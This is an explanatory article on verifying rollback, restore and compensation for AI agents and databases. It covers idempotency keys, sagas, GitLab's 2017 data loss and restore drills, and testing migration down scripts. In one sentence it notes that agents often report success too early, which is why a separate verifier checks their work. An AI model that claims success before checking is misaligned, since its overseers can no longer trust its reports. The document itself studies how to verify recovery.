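# Rollback, partial failure and restore in claims about AI agent reliability

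## What a recovery path is and what it means to verify one

An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on other software, for example by editing files, changing database records, sending messages or making payments. Developers and evaluators usually call an agent reliable when it finishes a large share of the tasks they set it. A reliability claim is a statement that people can depend on an agent for some kind of work, and the evidence for it tends to come from runs in which the other software worked correctly. But real systems also drop connections, crash halfway through a job and lose data. Engineers have spent decades working out how to recover from such failures, and most of their vocabulary, which comes from databases, also applies to agents.

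The language model only produces text. The agent runtime is the software that sends the model its instructions, executes its tool calls, passes the results back and keeps records of them. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as "renew subscription 99". After a failure, the model has only the information the runtime gives it, which is often very little. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which also uses a subscription renewal as its example, observes that a runtime that meets a tool error typically either crashes or pastes the error message into the model's input.

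### A payment without a confirmation

Suppose an agent has to renew a company's software subscription. The payment service charges the company's card, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent gets a timeout error, which it might also have got if its request had never reached the service. If it tries again, it may charge the card twice. If it assumes the payment went through and is wrong, the subscription lapses without anyone noticing. If it stops, nobody knows whether the company has paid. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) describes the same three bad choices for an agent that updates a support ticket.

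This is a lost acknowledgment, meaning that the action took effect but the confirmation never reached the caller. On the happy path, every step of a task works as intended. Here, those steps are the request, the charge and the confirmation. The recovery path consists of the steps that bring a system back to an acceptable state after a step has failed or done harm. In a sensible recovery path for the renewal, the agent checks whether the payment service already has a charge for this invoice, records the charge if it does, and calls again only after confirming that there is none.

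A renewal usually involves charging the customer, updating the expiry date in the customer database and filing the invoice. If the charge goes through but the expiry date doesn't change, the result is a partial failure, in which some of an operation's effects are in place and others are missing. A total failure is often easier to deal with, since nothing has changed and the agent can start over.

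One defence against the double charge is idempotency, the property that repeating a request has no effect beyond that of the first. The payment company Stripe provides it through a key, a unique string that the client attaches to its request. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the server saves the result of the first request under that key and returns the same result to later requests that carry it, so a client whose connection failed can safely repeat the call. This protection fails if the runtime generates a new key for every attempt. Stripe can also remove keys once they are 24 hours old and then treats a repeated key as a new request, so an agent that resumes an abandoned renewal two days later could charge the card again. If the saved result is a server error, every retry with the same key returns that error instead of completing the renewal.

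Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, required the same property of recovery itself. A crash can interrupt an undo as easily as the original work, so repeating a completed undo must change nothing.

### Rollback, restore, fixing forward and compensation

Now suppose the agent has done some harm. It renewed the wrong plan and overwrote the customer's record on the way.

A rollback undoes a change and returns the system to its earlier state. Databases routinely do this for transactions, which are groups of changes that must either all take effect or all leave no trace. They commonly use write-ahead logging, in which the database records each change in a log on durable storage before it alters the data itself. After a crash, it reads the log, repeats the changes of finished transactions where necessary and reverses those of unfinished ones. The database can roll back only its own data,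 and only until the transaction commits, which makes the changes permanent.

A restore rebuilds lost or damaged data from a stored copy. The damage must not have reached that copy, which rules out replicas that synchronise automatically, a common substitute. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter on how the company protects stored data, points out that a mistaken deletion will reach these replicas too, probably before anyone can stop it. A restore also loses any changes made after the copy. If exporting a database takes 40 minutes, a restore from the latest export may lose up to 40 minutes of changes.

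Fixing forward means repairing a fault with another change instead of a rollback. For example, an agent that renewed a subscription on the wrong plan leaves the renewal in the history and switches the subscription to the right plan.

Compensation is a new action that offsets an earlier one nobody can erase. The payment service cannot erase the charge, but it can issue a refund. The idea is much older than computing. Gray noted that accountants never alter the books, and instead annotate the error and make a compensating entry. He already used the term "compensating transactions" for corrections such as paying an underpaid person the missing sum.

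Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, made a general method of it, and engineers who speak of compensation today usually have their paper in mind. Their problem was the transaction that runs for hours or days and locks records that other users are waiting for. They proposed splitting it into short transactions T1, T2, …, Tn, each of which commits at once, and pairing each with a compensating transaction C1, C2 and so on. They called the whole sequence a saga. The system guarantees one of two histories. Either every step completes,

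T1, T2, …, Tn

or the saga stops after some step j and the system compensates in reverse order,

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1.

A customer who wants five airline seats gets five or none, even if the system crashes after booking three. If the completed steps are worth keeping, the system can also recover forwards by restarting from a saved point and running the missing steps.

Compensation does not restore the earlier state, and trying to do so would often be a mistake. To cancel a seat, the compensating transaction subtracts one from the current number of reservations. If it instead restored the count from before the booking, it would erase every reservation other customers had made since. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) therefore requires only that compensation reach a consistent state, which may differ from the state the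 system would have been in had the original transaction never run. Its example is a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop may owe a full refund or only store credit. It also has to decide whether to cancel the replacement stock it ordered because of the sale, and whether to keep the customer on its mailing list. These decisions depend on the shop's policy, so a programmer needs to know that policy to write the compensation correctly.

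Korth and his colleagues also hold that a compensation, once begun, must complete. But a recovery path is a program and can have faults of its own. Garcia-Molina and Salem had already described what happens if the compensating code contains a bug. The system aborts the code, runs it again and probably hits the same bug, so it can neither finish the saga nor cancel it. They suggested keeping a second version of the step, written differently, or else calling in a programmer, which they admitted was inelegant but practical.

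### What can be undone

How well any of these methods works depends on what the agent did. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built for agents that operate ordinary applications. It marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. An effect is reversible if the earlier state can be restored exactly, as with an edit to a private file that has a copy. The subscription charge is compensatable, since a refund offsets it at a known cost. A message that discloses a customer's data to a stranger is irreversible.

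Gray made a similar distinction in 1981 between "protected" actions, which the system can undo, and "real" ones, such as a cash dispenser paying out. His rule was to delay real actions until the transaction commits. This is still good advice for an agent. If a task includes sending an email, the agent should do that last.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent or other actor must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without giving the agent any way to write the state back. The paper uses five classes in all, including one for actions with no effect and one for damage that is hard to recover from because the repair needs a human, an outside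 process or unbounded effort.

The boundaries between the classes are blurry. Garcia-Molina and Salem thought that a second letter explaining the problem could compensate for the first. Two recent designs for agent systems, *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) and *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), treat a sent email as irreversible. Both views are defensible, because a correction may be good enough for a wrong invoice but useless for a leaked password. An action's class can also depend on its setting. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, deleting a file is irreversible if the file is in a remote store that the runtime does not control.

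Waghmare and Sufi had this difficulty with their own catalogue of tools. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, 75 of the 148 ratings matched the catalogue's draft labels and 67 were more pessimistic. The AI suggested most of these ratings and one author approved them, so they are weak evidence about which labels are right. They do show that "reversible" is a judgment on which reviewers may differ.

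### Four states of knowledge

"We can undo that" may rest on any of four states of knowledge about a recovery path.

1. The path is documented. A manual explains how to refund a charge.
2. The path exists. The refund function is in place and the agent has permission to call it.
3. The path ran without an error. The agent requested the refund and the payment service returned a success code.
4. The path brought back the right state. An independent check found one net charge on the card, an active subscription and no damage to other records.

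Only the last of these is verification.

An undo can run cleanly and still produce the wrong result. Git, the program that most software developers use to keep versions of their code, records a set of changes as a "commit". Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool whose documentation gives the soft reset as a way to undo a commit. After an ordinary commit, the soft reset restored everything they measured. They then let the tool commit during a pending merge, when Git is partway through combining two lines of work and keeps marker files to record that state. This time the soft reset restored the branch, the staged changes and the files, but not the merge markers. In another test, a colleague added a commit after the agent's, and the undo removed the colleague's commit from the tip of the branch and left the agent's in place.

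Each scenario used only two test files, so the experiment doesn't show how often these problems occur in practice. But one counterexample is enough to disprove an unconditional claim that the undo works. A check after an ordinary commit would have missed both problems, so verification supports a claim only for the conditions tested.

Comparing the result with the earlier state can also be the wrong check. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, the agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo dropped the table. The database then matched its original state exactly, but the other person's row was lost. In their file tests, restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased a later edit in all four variants. A merge that removed only the agent's change kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph, and did not proceed when both edits touched the same line.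 In an acceptable end state, therefore, the harm is gone and other people's later work is still there.

Yang and colleagues build a condition of this kind into their system. A task counts as complete only if a fresh check of the applications shows that the desired values are in place and that a list of protected facts still holds. A separate verifier performs this check and shares none of the acting agent's internal reasoning, because agents often report success too early. Testers use the term "oracle" for an independent check that decides whether a run ended in the right state.

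Testers usually produce a recovery for the oracle to examine in one of two ways. A recovery drill carries out a rollback or restore and checks the resulting state. Fault injection causes a chosen failure, for instance by discarding the payment service's confirmation, so that testers can observe the response. Google Cloud's *Perform testing for recovery from data loss* recommends judging such a test on the integrity of the data and on whether the recovery time and the amount of recent data lost meet targets set beforehand.

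A happy-path run does not test recovery. Suppose an agent completes 95 of 100 renewals while the payment service answers every call. The lookup for an existing charge, the reuse of the old key and the refund never execute, so the success rate does not measure them. Perhaps agents that do better at the ordinary task also recover better from its failures, but that is a guess until someone tests both. Many agent designs may have no recovery path to test. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works it classified. A reliability claim covers recovery only if someone has also run the recovery path and checked the state it left behind.

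## GitLab's 2017 data loss and the practice of restore drills

People who let an agent change a live database rely on backups to repair its worst mistakes. GitLab, which hosts software projects, was relying on its backups when one of its engineers accidentally deleted the main database of GitLab.com on 31 January 2017. AI played no part in the accident, but GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes every recovery route the company thought it had and explains why each one failed or took so long.

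### The deletion

GitLab.com kept its data in a PostgreSQL database. One primary server handled all the load, and a secondary server kept a running copy so that it could take over if the primary failed. On the evening of 31 January, the load rose sharply. GitLab attributed this to spam and to a background job to delete a GitLab employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse. By about 23:00 UTC, the secondary had fallen so far behind that the primary had already discarded log records the secondary still needed. GitLab kept no archive of these records, so its engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and copy the whole database from the primary again.

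The copying program hung without printing anything useful. The engineers raised a setting on the primary, found that the primary would no longer restart, and had to lower a second setting that had been far too high for almost a year. The program still hung because it was waiting for the primary to start sending data. This is normal, but neither GitLab's own instructions nor the official documentation explained it clearly. At about 23:30 one engineer wondered whether the earlier attempts had left files behind and tried to wipe the data directory again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake. The engineer stopped it within a second or two of noticing, but about 300 GB of data had already been deleted.

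The worst damage of the night came from an attempt to recover from a smaller failure. GitLab was rebuilding the secondary database, a procedure it admitted was manual and poorly documented.

### Four routes back

GitLab had four procedures to fall back on. The standard one was a daily export of the database with a program called pg_dump, which a scheduled job uploaded to a storage bucket at Amazon. The engineers found the bucket empty. The database ran version 9.6 of PostgreSQL, but the job used version 9.2 of pg_dump, which stops with an error when the versions differ this much. GitLab's installation package chose the version by looking for a database on the same machine and used 9.2 if it found none. The job ran on an application server, which had no database.

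Every failed run sent an email, but the emails weren't signed as DMARC, an email authentication standard, requires. The receiving server rejected them, so nobody at GitLab knew that the exports were failing. InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com*, an early retelling, lists the broken backups and the empty bucket as separate failures, but the postmortem describes them as the same one.

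The second procedure was a daily snapshot of entire disks in Microsoft's Azure cloud. GitLab took these for the servers that stored Git data, but had never switched them on for the database servers because it assumed that its other backups were enough. Recovery might have been slow even with snapshots, because restoring one to a host in a different storage account could take days and had once taken more than a week.

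The third was replication to the secondary. A healthy secondary would have helped, because PostgreSQL replicates changes made through the database and so would not have copied the engineer's deletion of files on the disk. But the engineers had emptied the secondary shortly before.

That left snapshots made with LVM, a Linux tool for managing disks. GitLab took one every 24 hours to load recent data into staging, a copy of the service for testing, and had never meant them for disaster recovery. The last scheduled snapshot was almost a day old, but the team restored from one that an engineer had taken by hand at about 17:20 to get fresher data for a load test.

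Copying the data from staging back to production took about 18 hours because the staging environment used cheap disks that Azure limited to around 60 megabits per second. The copy also lacked webhooks, the settings that make GitLab.com notify other systems of events. GitLab removes them all when it loads data into staging so that tests don't trigger real notifications. To recover the webhooks, the team had to set up a second database from the original snapshot. The team also moved every ID counter forward by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse the IDs of lost ones.

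GitLab lost the database changes made after 17:20 UTC. The postmortem's summary gives the end of the lost period as 00:00, but a later passage gives 23:30, which is about when the deletion happened. GitLab estimated that the loss affected 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

Git repositories and wikis survived because GitLab stored them separately from the database. The restored database was internally consistent but older than the repositories, so some users saw merge requests, which are proposals to add code to a project, still marked as open after the code had been added. GitLab recreated lost projects from their repositories, but without their issues or merge requests.

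Before that evening, nobody had checked that any of the four routes would restore the right state.

| Recovery route | State of knowledge before the outage |
|---|---|
| pg_dump exports | Documented only. There was no export to restore from. |
| Azure disk snapshots | None of the four, for the database servers. |
| Failover to the secondary | The path existed until the engineers emptied the secondary. GitLab reports no earlier test of it. |
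| LVM snapshots | Copying production data to staging ran without error every day. Copying it back was possible, but GitLab reports no test of it. |

GitLab recovered its data using a method that staff already used every day for another purpose. The problems were in the steps that daily use didn't involve, such as copying data back to production, which was slow. GitLab concluded that nobody had regularly tested the standard backups because nobody was responsible for them.

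### Recovery time and recovery point

The *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010), from the US standards institute NIST, defines two targets that engineers set for recoveries like this one. The recovery time objective (RTO) is the longest a system can stay unavailable before the effects become unacceptable. The recovery point objective (RPO) is the point in time before a failure to which an organisation can recover its data. People usually state the RPO as a duration, which is how much recent work the organisation can accept losing.

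GitLab had its database back at 17:00 UTC on 1 February, about 17 and a half hours after the deletion, with data that was about six hours old when the deletion happened. It would have missed an eight-hour RTO by more than nine hours. It would have met a 24-hour RPO, but that single result means little, because the data was that recent only because an engineer happened to want fresh data that afternoon. With one backup a day, GitLab could not have promised to lose less than a day's data even if every backup had worked.

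NIST also distinguishes the RTO from the maximum tolerable downtime, which is how long the business process can stop. The RTO should normally be shorter, because work remains after the system comes back. GitLab, for example, needed about another hour to restore the webhooks and confirm that everything was working as expected.

GitLab's *Database*, a page of its staff handbook, now sets targets of at most eight hours to recover from a full backup and at most 60 seconds of data loss if the primary database fails. GitLab takes hourly snapshots and continuously archives the database's log, so engineers can restore a snapshot and replay the log to just before a disaster.

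### What GitLab tests now

Under GitLab's current disaster recovery policy, an automated job restores the production database to a new server every day and runs queries on it to check the data. Every hour, another job picks a random snapshot of the disks that hold Git repositories, restores it to a new disk and looks for recent commits. The check for recent commits is a simple test oracle because it fails if the snapshot is empty or a month old, even though restoring such a snapshot can run without an error.

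The policy exempts files in object storage from automated restore tests, on the grounds that versioning and delayed deletion already protect them. This may well be a reasonable use of effort, but it means the policy requires no automated test of recovering these files.

GitLab has also changed how it learns of a failure. In 2017 the lack of an error message looked like success. According to GitLab's *PostgreSQL Backups*, an internal guide with parts dating from 2020 and 2021, each successful test now sends a notification to a monitoring service, which pages an engineer if the notifications stop.

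The guide describes two daily tests of the production backups. One runs soon after a full backup finishes and mainly checks that backup. The other runs just after the next backup has started, when the restore has to replay many hours of archived log, so it would also expose a gap in the log. The guide's manual instructions still describe an older backup tool, with a note to update them. The automated restore is less likely to go out of date unnoticed because it breaks when something changes.

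These tests go well beyond anything GitLab had in 2017, but they check each store separately. As the policy describes them, they would not catch a mismatch between a restored database and the Git repositories, which some users encountered after the outage.

GitLab also holds Game Days four times a year, when staff respond to a simulated incident and record how long recovery takes and how much data would be lost. According to GitLab's *Measuring Recovery Activities*, recovering the Git repository servers from the simulated loss of a data-centre zone took 1 hour 20 minutes in June 2024 and 4 hours 15 minutes in January 2026. The second figure includes some preparation that the first left out, but new servers had also failed to boot properly. In an August 2024 exercise with the database servers, the team ran into a limit on the number of snapshots. Staff would probably not have found either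 problem by reading the recovery plan.

The recorded times can also understate how long recovery would take. In a January 2026 exercise on rerouting traffic, trouble with a staff member's own computer and unrelated software failures added a few hours. GitLab left these out and recorded 1 hour 25 minutes. That makes sense if the aim is to compare exercises, but in a real outage customers would have waited through those hours too.

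Most of these exercises ran in staging. GitLab's *FY26* roadmap for disaster recovery says this avoided disruption, and sets a goal of moving some of them into production. In one production exercise, GitLab restored Git servers without replacing any live ones. In 2024 GitLab acknowledged that it had not yet simulated the full loss of a zone on GitLab.com. It estimated recovery time by assuming that staff could restore every service in parallel. GitLab's *Zonal and Regional Recovery Guide* names the team that validates recovery from the loss of a zone.

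### What standards and laws require

GitLab's exercises follow a practice that is much older than its outage. In NIST's contingency planning guide, the amount of testing depends on how much harm an outage would cause. For a low-impact system, a tabletop exercise is enough, in which the responsible staff talk through a scenario. A moderate-impact system needs a functional exercise that includes some recovery from backup media. A high-impact system needs a full-scale exercise that switches to another site and brings the system back to a known state. Each organisation decides how often to test, although the guide's sample policy specifies annual tests. It also sets its own success criteria, which the guide advises writing before the test.

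A tabletop exercise can confirm only that a recovery method is documented. If GitLab had held one in January 2017, the participants could have named four ways to recover the database without learning whether any of them worked.

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards, is more specific about backups. One control requires an organisation to test that its backups are readable and intact, for instance by comparing a random sample of backup files with the originals. A stricter one requires it to restore selected system functions from a sample of the backups and see whether they work. Open Security Architecture, a site that republishes the catalogue, lists the first control for moderate- and high-impact systems and the second only for high-impact ones. Again, the organisation chooses how often to run these tests.

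Even sampling files, the weaker control, would have exposed GitLab's empty bucket, because there were no files to sample. But sampling files from the staging snapshot might not reveal that a full copy takes 18 hours. Measuring that time requires restoring the whole database.

Passing a restore drill is hard to define. *Test Data Recovery*, a Center for Internet Security specification for measuring one of its safeguards, counts how many sampled backups work properly after a restore. That count depends on the organisation knowing what a properly working restore looks like. GitLab's restored database, for example, would have looked fine to anyone who didn't know that the webhooks were missing.

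The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and others since January 2025. It requires them to test their continuity and recovery plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to systems that support critical functions. Except at the smallest firms, the tests must include cyber-attack scenarios and a switch from the main systems to backups and spare capacity. Firms must also test their backup and restore procedures, but the act requires this only "periodically". For smaller firms under a simplified regime, a supplementary European Commission regulation of 2024 requires these backup and restore tests at least once a year or upon every major change to the plan.

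Under DORA, firms set their own recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, taking into account how critical it is. DORA sets no general limit on recovery time or lost records. After a real incident, firms must check and reconcile the recovered data, and when they rebuild data from outside parties, they must make sure it is consistent between systems. Such a reconciliation should find faults like the one in GitLab's open merge requests.

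### Breaking things on purpose

Google goes further and breaks its own live systems. Its engineers began the Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Krishnan (2012), in *Weathering the Unexpected*, describes it as an annual, company-wide exercise that lasts several days. The organisers cause real failures and bar key experts and managers from helping, to see whether anyone else can do the work. Krishnan wants teams to continuously test routine failures, such as one service switching to its backup, instead of waiting for the annual event.

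One exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in California. The organisers shut down a data centre, and some teams moved their services to their own workstations. The organisers then disconnected the headquarters as well, and these improvised backups failed. Offices elsewhere were ready to take over urgent alerts, but the change needed to redirect them depended on a system that was down. An approvals system switched over correctly, but nobody could approve anything because everyone with that authority was at headquarters.

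Written plans also failed when tested. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, and the organisers learned that the line held only 40. In a simulated power cut, staff needed to buy a large amount of diesel but didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, and one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his personal credit card.

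In DiRT, a team that knows its service would not survive a test can declare a failure in advance, and the organisers then exempt the service from the outage. A team can pass only if its service survives the actual test.

Such tests can cause the outages they are meant to prevent. Krishnan acknowledges that DiRT has caused accidental outages and some loss of revenue, and that it occupies hundreds of staff for days. The Missouri Office of Administration, by contrast, advises that an exercise should never disrupt normal operations.

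Krishnan answers that the failures will happen anyway, and that it is better to meet them when the right people are at hand and expecting trouble. At Google, a team from several departments reviews every test, each test needs a plan for reversing it, and a command centre watches all of them and steps in when something goes wrong. Engineers can first try a new test in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, but Krishnan warns that the sandbox may be configured differently from the real system, which would make the result less realistic. He also recommends starting with small, safe tests, as Google did, although some of its early tests were not very useful.

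The answer is sensible, but it rests on experience at one very large company. Krishnan gives no count of the outages DiRT prevented to compare with those it caused, and a small firm can't keep hundreds of engineers on call for a drill.

The objection is much weaker against restore tests. GitLab's daily job builds a new server and restores the backup there without touching the live database, so a failed test takes up some computing time and an engineer's attention. A firm with one database could do the same. A drill is riskier when it has to change the running system, for example by switching live traffic to another site or rolling back a change that people are already using.

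## Testing the rollback of database migrations

Rolling back a change on a live database is harder than restoring a backup to a spare server, because people keep using the database in the meantime. The change is often to the schema, which defines the database's tables, columns and rules. Developers change it with a schema migration, a script that they store with the application's code and run once on each copy of the database. Many tools let them pair this "up" script with a "down" script that reverses it. *Generating down migrations*, a guide from the database tool maker Prisma, also calls the down script a "migration rollback".

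Redgate's *Undo migrations*, from the manual for the migration tool Flyway, gives a small example. The up script creates a table of cars, adds a driving-licence column to the table of owners and inserts DeLorean into the table of brands. The down script deletes DeLorean, drops the column and then drops the table of cars, undoing the steps in reverse order as the compensations in a saga do.

### When a migration stops halfway

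A migration often has several statements, and any of them can fail, for example because existing rows violate a new constraint. Which changes remain after the failure depends on the database engine.

PostgreSQL can run nearly all schema changes inside a transaction, so a failure at the third statement also undoes the first two. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Transactional DDL in PostgreSQL* demonstrates this with a session that begins a transaction, creates a table, inserts a row and rolls back. Afterwards the table doesn't exist. In MySQL 5.0, the same commands leave the table and its row in place, because creating a table commits and ends the transaction, so the rollback has nothing to undo.

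According to *Atomic Data Definition Statement Support*, a page of the MySQL 8.4 manual, most schema statements now take either full effect or none, even if the server halts partway through. But each statement still commits on its own, and the MySQL 9.5 manual has the same rule. In *Bug #28727 ALTER TABLE does not roll back* (2007), a user reported this as a fault after dropping a column inside a transaction, rolling back and finding the column still missing. MySQL staff replied that the manual already described this behaviour.

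A MySQL migration that fails at its third statement leaves the first two changes in place. The down script often doesn't help, because its author assumed that the whole up script had run. Atlas (2024), a company that makes a migration tool, gives the example of a migration that should add two columns but adds only one. The down script then fails when it tries to drop the missing column. Django's *migrations.txt*, part of the documentation for a popular web framework, advises MySQL users to "manually unpick the changes" before trying again.

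Redgate's *Dealing with Failed SQL Migrations in MariaDB or MySQL* describes spending up to 24 hours rebuilding a production database, and favors an idempotent rollback script that works from whatever point the migration reached. Such a script could check which columns exist before it drops any. Testing it would require stopping the up script after each statement in turn and running the rollback from there.

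A failed migration can leave partial changes in PostgreSQL too. GitLab uses only PostgreSQL and by default runs each migration in one transaction, but its *Migration Style Guide* lists exceptions. One way of building an index, CREATE INDEX CONCURRENTLY, has to run outside a transaction. Large updates run in batches that commit separately. A migration may also change a second database, which the transaction doesn't cover.

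### Two tests that run the down script

Liquibase, another migration tool, has a command for testing rollbacks. If a database is waiting for three changes, Liquibase's *update-testing-rollback* takes these steps:

1. Apply changes 1, 2 and 3.
2. Roll back change 3, then 2, then 1.
3. Apply all three again.

The last step would catch a rollback of change 1 that left its table behind, because the second attempt to create that table would stop with an error. But the documented steps don't compare the database before the change with the database after the rollback. A change that converts every email address to lower case would pass with an empty rollback, because converting the addresses a second time causes no error. A pass therefore shows only that the recovery path ran without an error. The complete test cycle in Liquibase's *What is a rollback?* includes a check that the database is back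 in its previous state, but users have to add that check themselves.

GitLab has automated part of this testing. *Reversibility of DB migrations*, an early issue on the company's tracker that mentions version 8.17.2, describes the reversibility of GitLab's migrations as "poor" and gives three reasons. GitLab's own functions for adding indexes and foreign keys had no reverse step by default. Developers were merging migrations that used these functions without separate up and down scripts. No automated job checked that a migration could be reversed.

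GitLab now has such a job, which runs when a developer proposes a change to the code. GitLab's *db:check-migrations job* explains its purpose, and *migration_schema_validator.rb*, the program that implements it in version 17.6, contains the exact steps. The job runs the down script of each new migration, newest first, and writes the resulting schema to a text file. It compares this file with the schema from before the developer's change and fails if any line differs. It then runs the migrations up again and compares the result with the schema file the developer submitted.

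A pass here is better evidence than a pass in Liquibase because it means that the rollback restored the schema. But the schema file contains none of the users' data, so a pass doesn't show that the rollback restored the data.

### How a rollback can pass and lose every name

Consider a table of users with two columns, an ID and a full name. A developer wants to store first and last names separately and writes this migration for PostgreSQL:

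```sql
-- up
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN first_name text;
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN last_name text;
UPDATE users
   SET first_name = split_part(full_name, ' ', 1),
       last_name  = split_part(full_name, ' ', 2);
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN full_name;

-- down
ALTER TABLE users ADD COLUMN full_name text;
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN first_name;
ALTER TABLE users DROP COLUMN last_name;
```

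After both scripts have run, the columns are `id` and `full_name` again, with the same types in the same order, so the schema comparison passes. But every `full_name` is now NULL, the database's marker for a missing value, and the down script has also deleted the first and last names.

Real migrations can look much like this. GitLab's style guide illustrates an unrelated point about locks with a one-line migration that removes the `full_name` column from a `users` table. Because the line includes the column's type, Rails, the framework GitLab uses, can automatically generate the reverse step, which adds back an empty column.

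If the table also has an `email` column after `full_name`, the comparison fails. PostgreSQL always adds a new column at the end, so the rollback leaves the order as `id`, `email`, `full_name`. GitLab documents this failure as a false positive and suggests adding a label to skip the job. The comparison would fail in the same way if the down script had brought back every name, so the failure doesn't show whether the data was restored. The label also turns off all the job's checks, including the one on the up script.

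The obvious fix is for the down script to fill `full_name` by joining the two parts with a space before it drops them, but a test with three rows is enough to show that this version is also faulty.

| Original name | First and last name after the up script | Full name after the original down script | Full name after the repaired down script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace | Ada, Lovelace | NULL | Ada Lovelace |
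| Gabriel García Márquez | Gabriel, García | NULL | Gabriel García |
| Plato | Plato, empty | NULL | Plato, with a stray space at the end |

The up script discards the third word of a name, so no down script can recover it from the two new columns. A developer who tested only with the two-word name Ada Lovelace would miss this and think the repaired script worked.

### What a better test would include

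A test therefore needs realistic rows. According to GitLab's style guide, hundreds of thousands of organisations run its migrations, some on databases with stale or inconsistent data. An empty test database can also hide a failure. If the original `full_name` column didn't allow missing values, a down script that restored it exactly would add it back with the same rule. In PostgreSQL, that succeeds on an empty table but fails on a table with rows, because the existing rows would have no value for the new column.

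Databases that should be identical can also differ in structure. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) describes migrations that drop 162 indexes by name. In one environment, three of the indexes had slightly different names, which stopped the migration run twice. A test on a newly created database would not have shown the problem.

The test also has to compare data. GitLab's guide to testing migrations describes a helper for this, `reversible_migration`, which runs a set of checks, migrates up, runs a second set, migrates down and then repeats the first set. If the first set included a check for the name Gabriel García Márquez, the helper would catch both faulty down scripts. GitLab requires tests for migrations that change data, but it doesn't enforce them for post-deployment migrations that change only the schema, such as those that remove unused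 columns. If the developer had split the names in one migration and dropped `full_name` in a later one, the second could have gone through without a data test, even though it destroys the original names.

A rollback should also keep the changes that users make between the update and the rollback. Suppose Ada changes her last name to King, Plato deletes his account and Grace Hopper signs up. A good rollback would leave the table with Ada King, Gabriel García Márquez and Grace Hopper. As with Waghmare and Sufi's dropped table, a comparison with the state before the migration would reject this good rollback and pass one that had erased all three users' changes.

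A tester therefore has to work out the expected rows beforehand, using the new value for any row that somebody changed and the old value for the rest. Comparing columns by name would avoid GitLab's false alarm about column order. GitLab already runs migrations on a clone of a database to estimate how long they will take on GitLab.com, and a rollback test could use a similar copy to get realistic rows.

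### The case against down scripts

Many practitioners think testing a down script is a lot of work for a script that nobody should run. The Atlas essay says its author had worked on projects with thousands of down scripts and had never run one in a real environment. Atlas also interviewed software engineers and found only one team that routinely ran down scripts in production, and that team wasn't happy with the results. The essay doesn't give the number of interviews, and it introduces Atlas's own alternative to down scripts.

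Still, GitLab's practice supports the claim. Its style guide requires every migration to have a down script, but if a migration causes trouble on GitLab.com, the company's engineers fix forward. GitLab advises customers who run their own copy to restore the backup from before the upgrade. Developers mainly use the down scripts on their own machines. GitLab's automated job thus tests a recovery path that the company doesn't plan to use in production.

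OpenStack, an open-source project for running cloud services, went further and proposed removing down scripts from all its software. *No More Downward SQL Schema Migrations* argues that many migrations alter data in ways that are difficult or impossible to reverse, that down scripts had received little testing, and that there was no demand for them. It recommends restoring the database to a known-good state instead.

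Atlas also objects that a down script can destroy data even when it works as written. If the up script added a column, the down script drops it along with any data users have entered in it, and running the up script again doesn't bring that data back. A neglected script is especially risky because it will probably first run for real during an incident, when engineers are under pressure to restore service.

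Redgate's *Implementing a roll back strategy* generally recommends fixing forward on a live database. If version 4 of a schema is faulty, developers write a version 5 with the same structure as version 3. This is usually simpler and keeps a record of what happened. Redgate still considers a rollback appropriate for a database that hasn't gone live since the change, or for a migration so harmful that it must never run anywhere again.

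Another option is an expand-and-contract change, which makes it less likely that anyone will have to reverse the schema. For the names, developers would add the two new columns and have the application write to both the old column and the new ones. They would then copy the existing names across, switch the application to reading the new columns, and drop `full_name` once nothing used it. Until that last step, they could return to an older version of the application without changing the schema. The software developer Simon Willison summarises a similar procedure that Stripe published in 2017. OpenStack's operators were discussing the idea two years earlier, and *SQL Schema Downgrades* (Fainberg, 2015) quotes one of them, Jesse Keating, calling such changes "additive migrations".

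### The alternatives need tests too

These are good reasons to avoid running down scripts in production, but fixing forward and restoring a backup can fail in the same ways. Redgate notes that the simplest way to fix forward, if a down script exists, is to copy it and release it as the next migration. For the names, that would produce an empty `full_name` column under a new version number. Redgate's *Automating Flyway Undos* points out that no script generated from the schema can bring back data that a migration has deleted. Engineers would have to restore an old copy beside the live database and transfer the names by user ID, much as GitLab recovered its webhooks in 2017.

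Redgate wants a fix-forward migration to go through the normal release procedure. It would then get as much testing as any other migration, but that testing may not include comparing the data.

A restore brings back the old names but loses whatever users wrote after the backup. Redgate insists on a well-tested backup and restore procedure, and argues that once it works, no migration script can break it. But other changes can. GitLab's exports failed in 2017 because of a mismatch between program versions, so one successful test doesn't show that the procedure will keep working.

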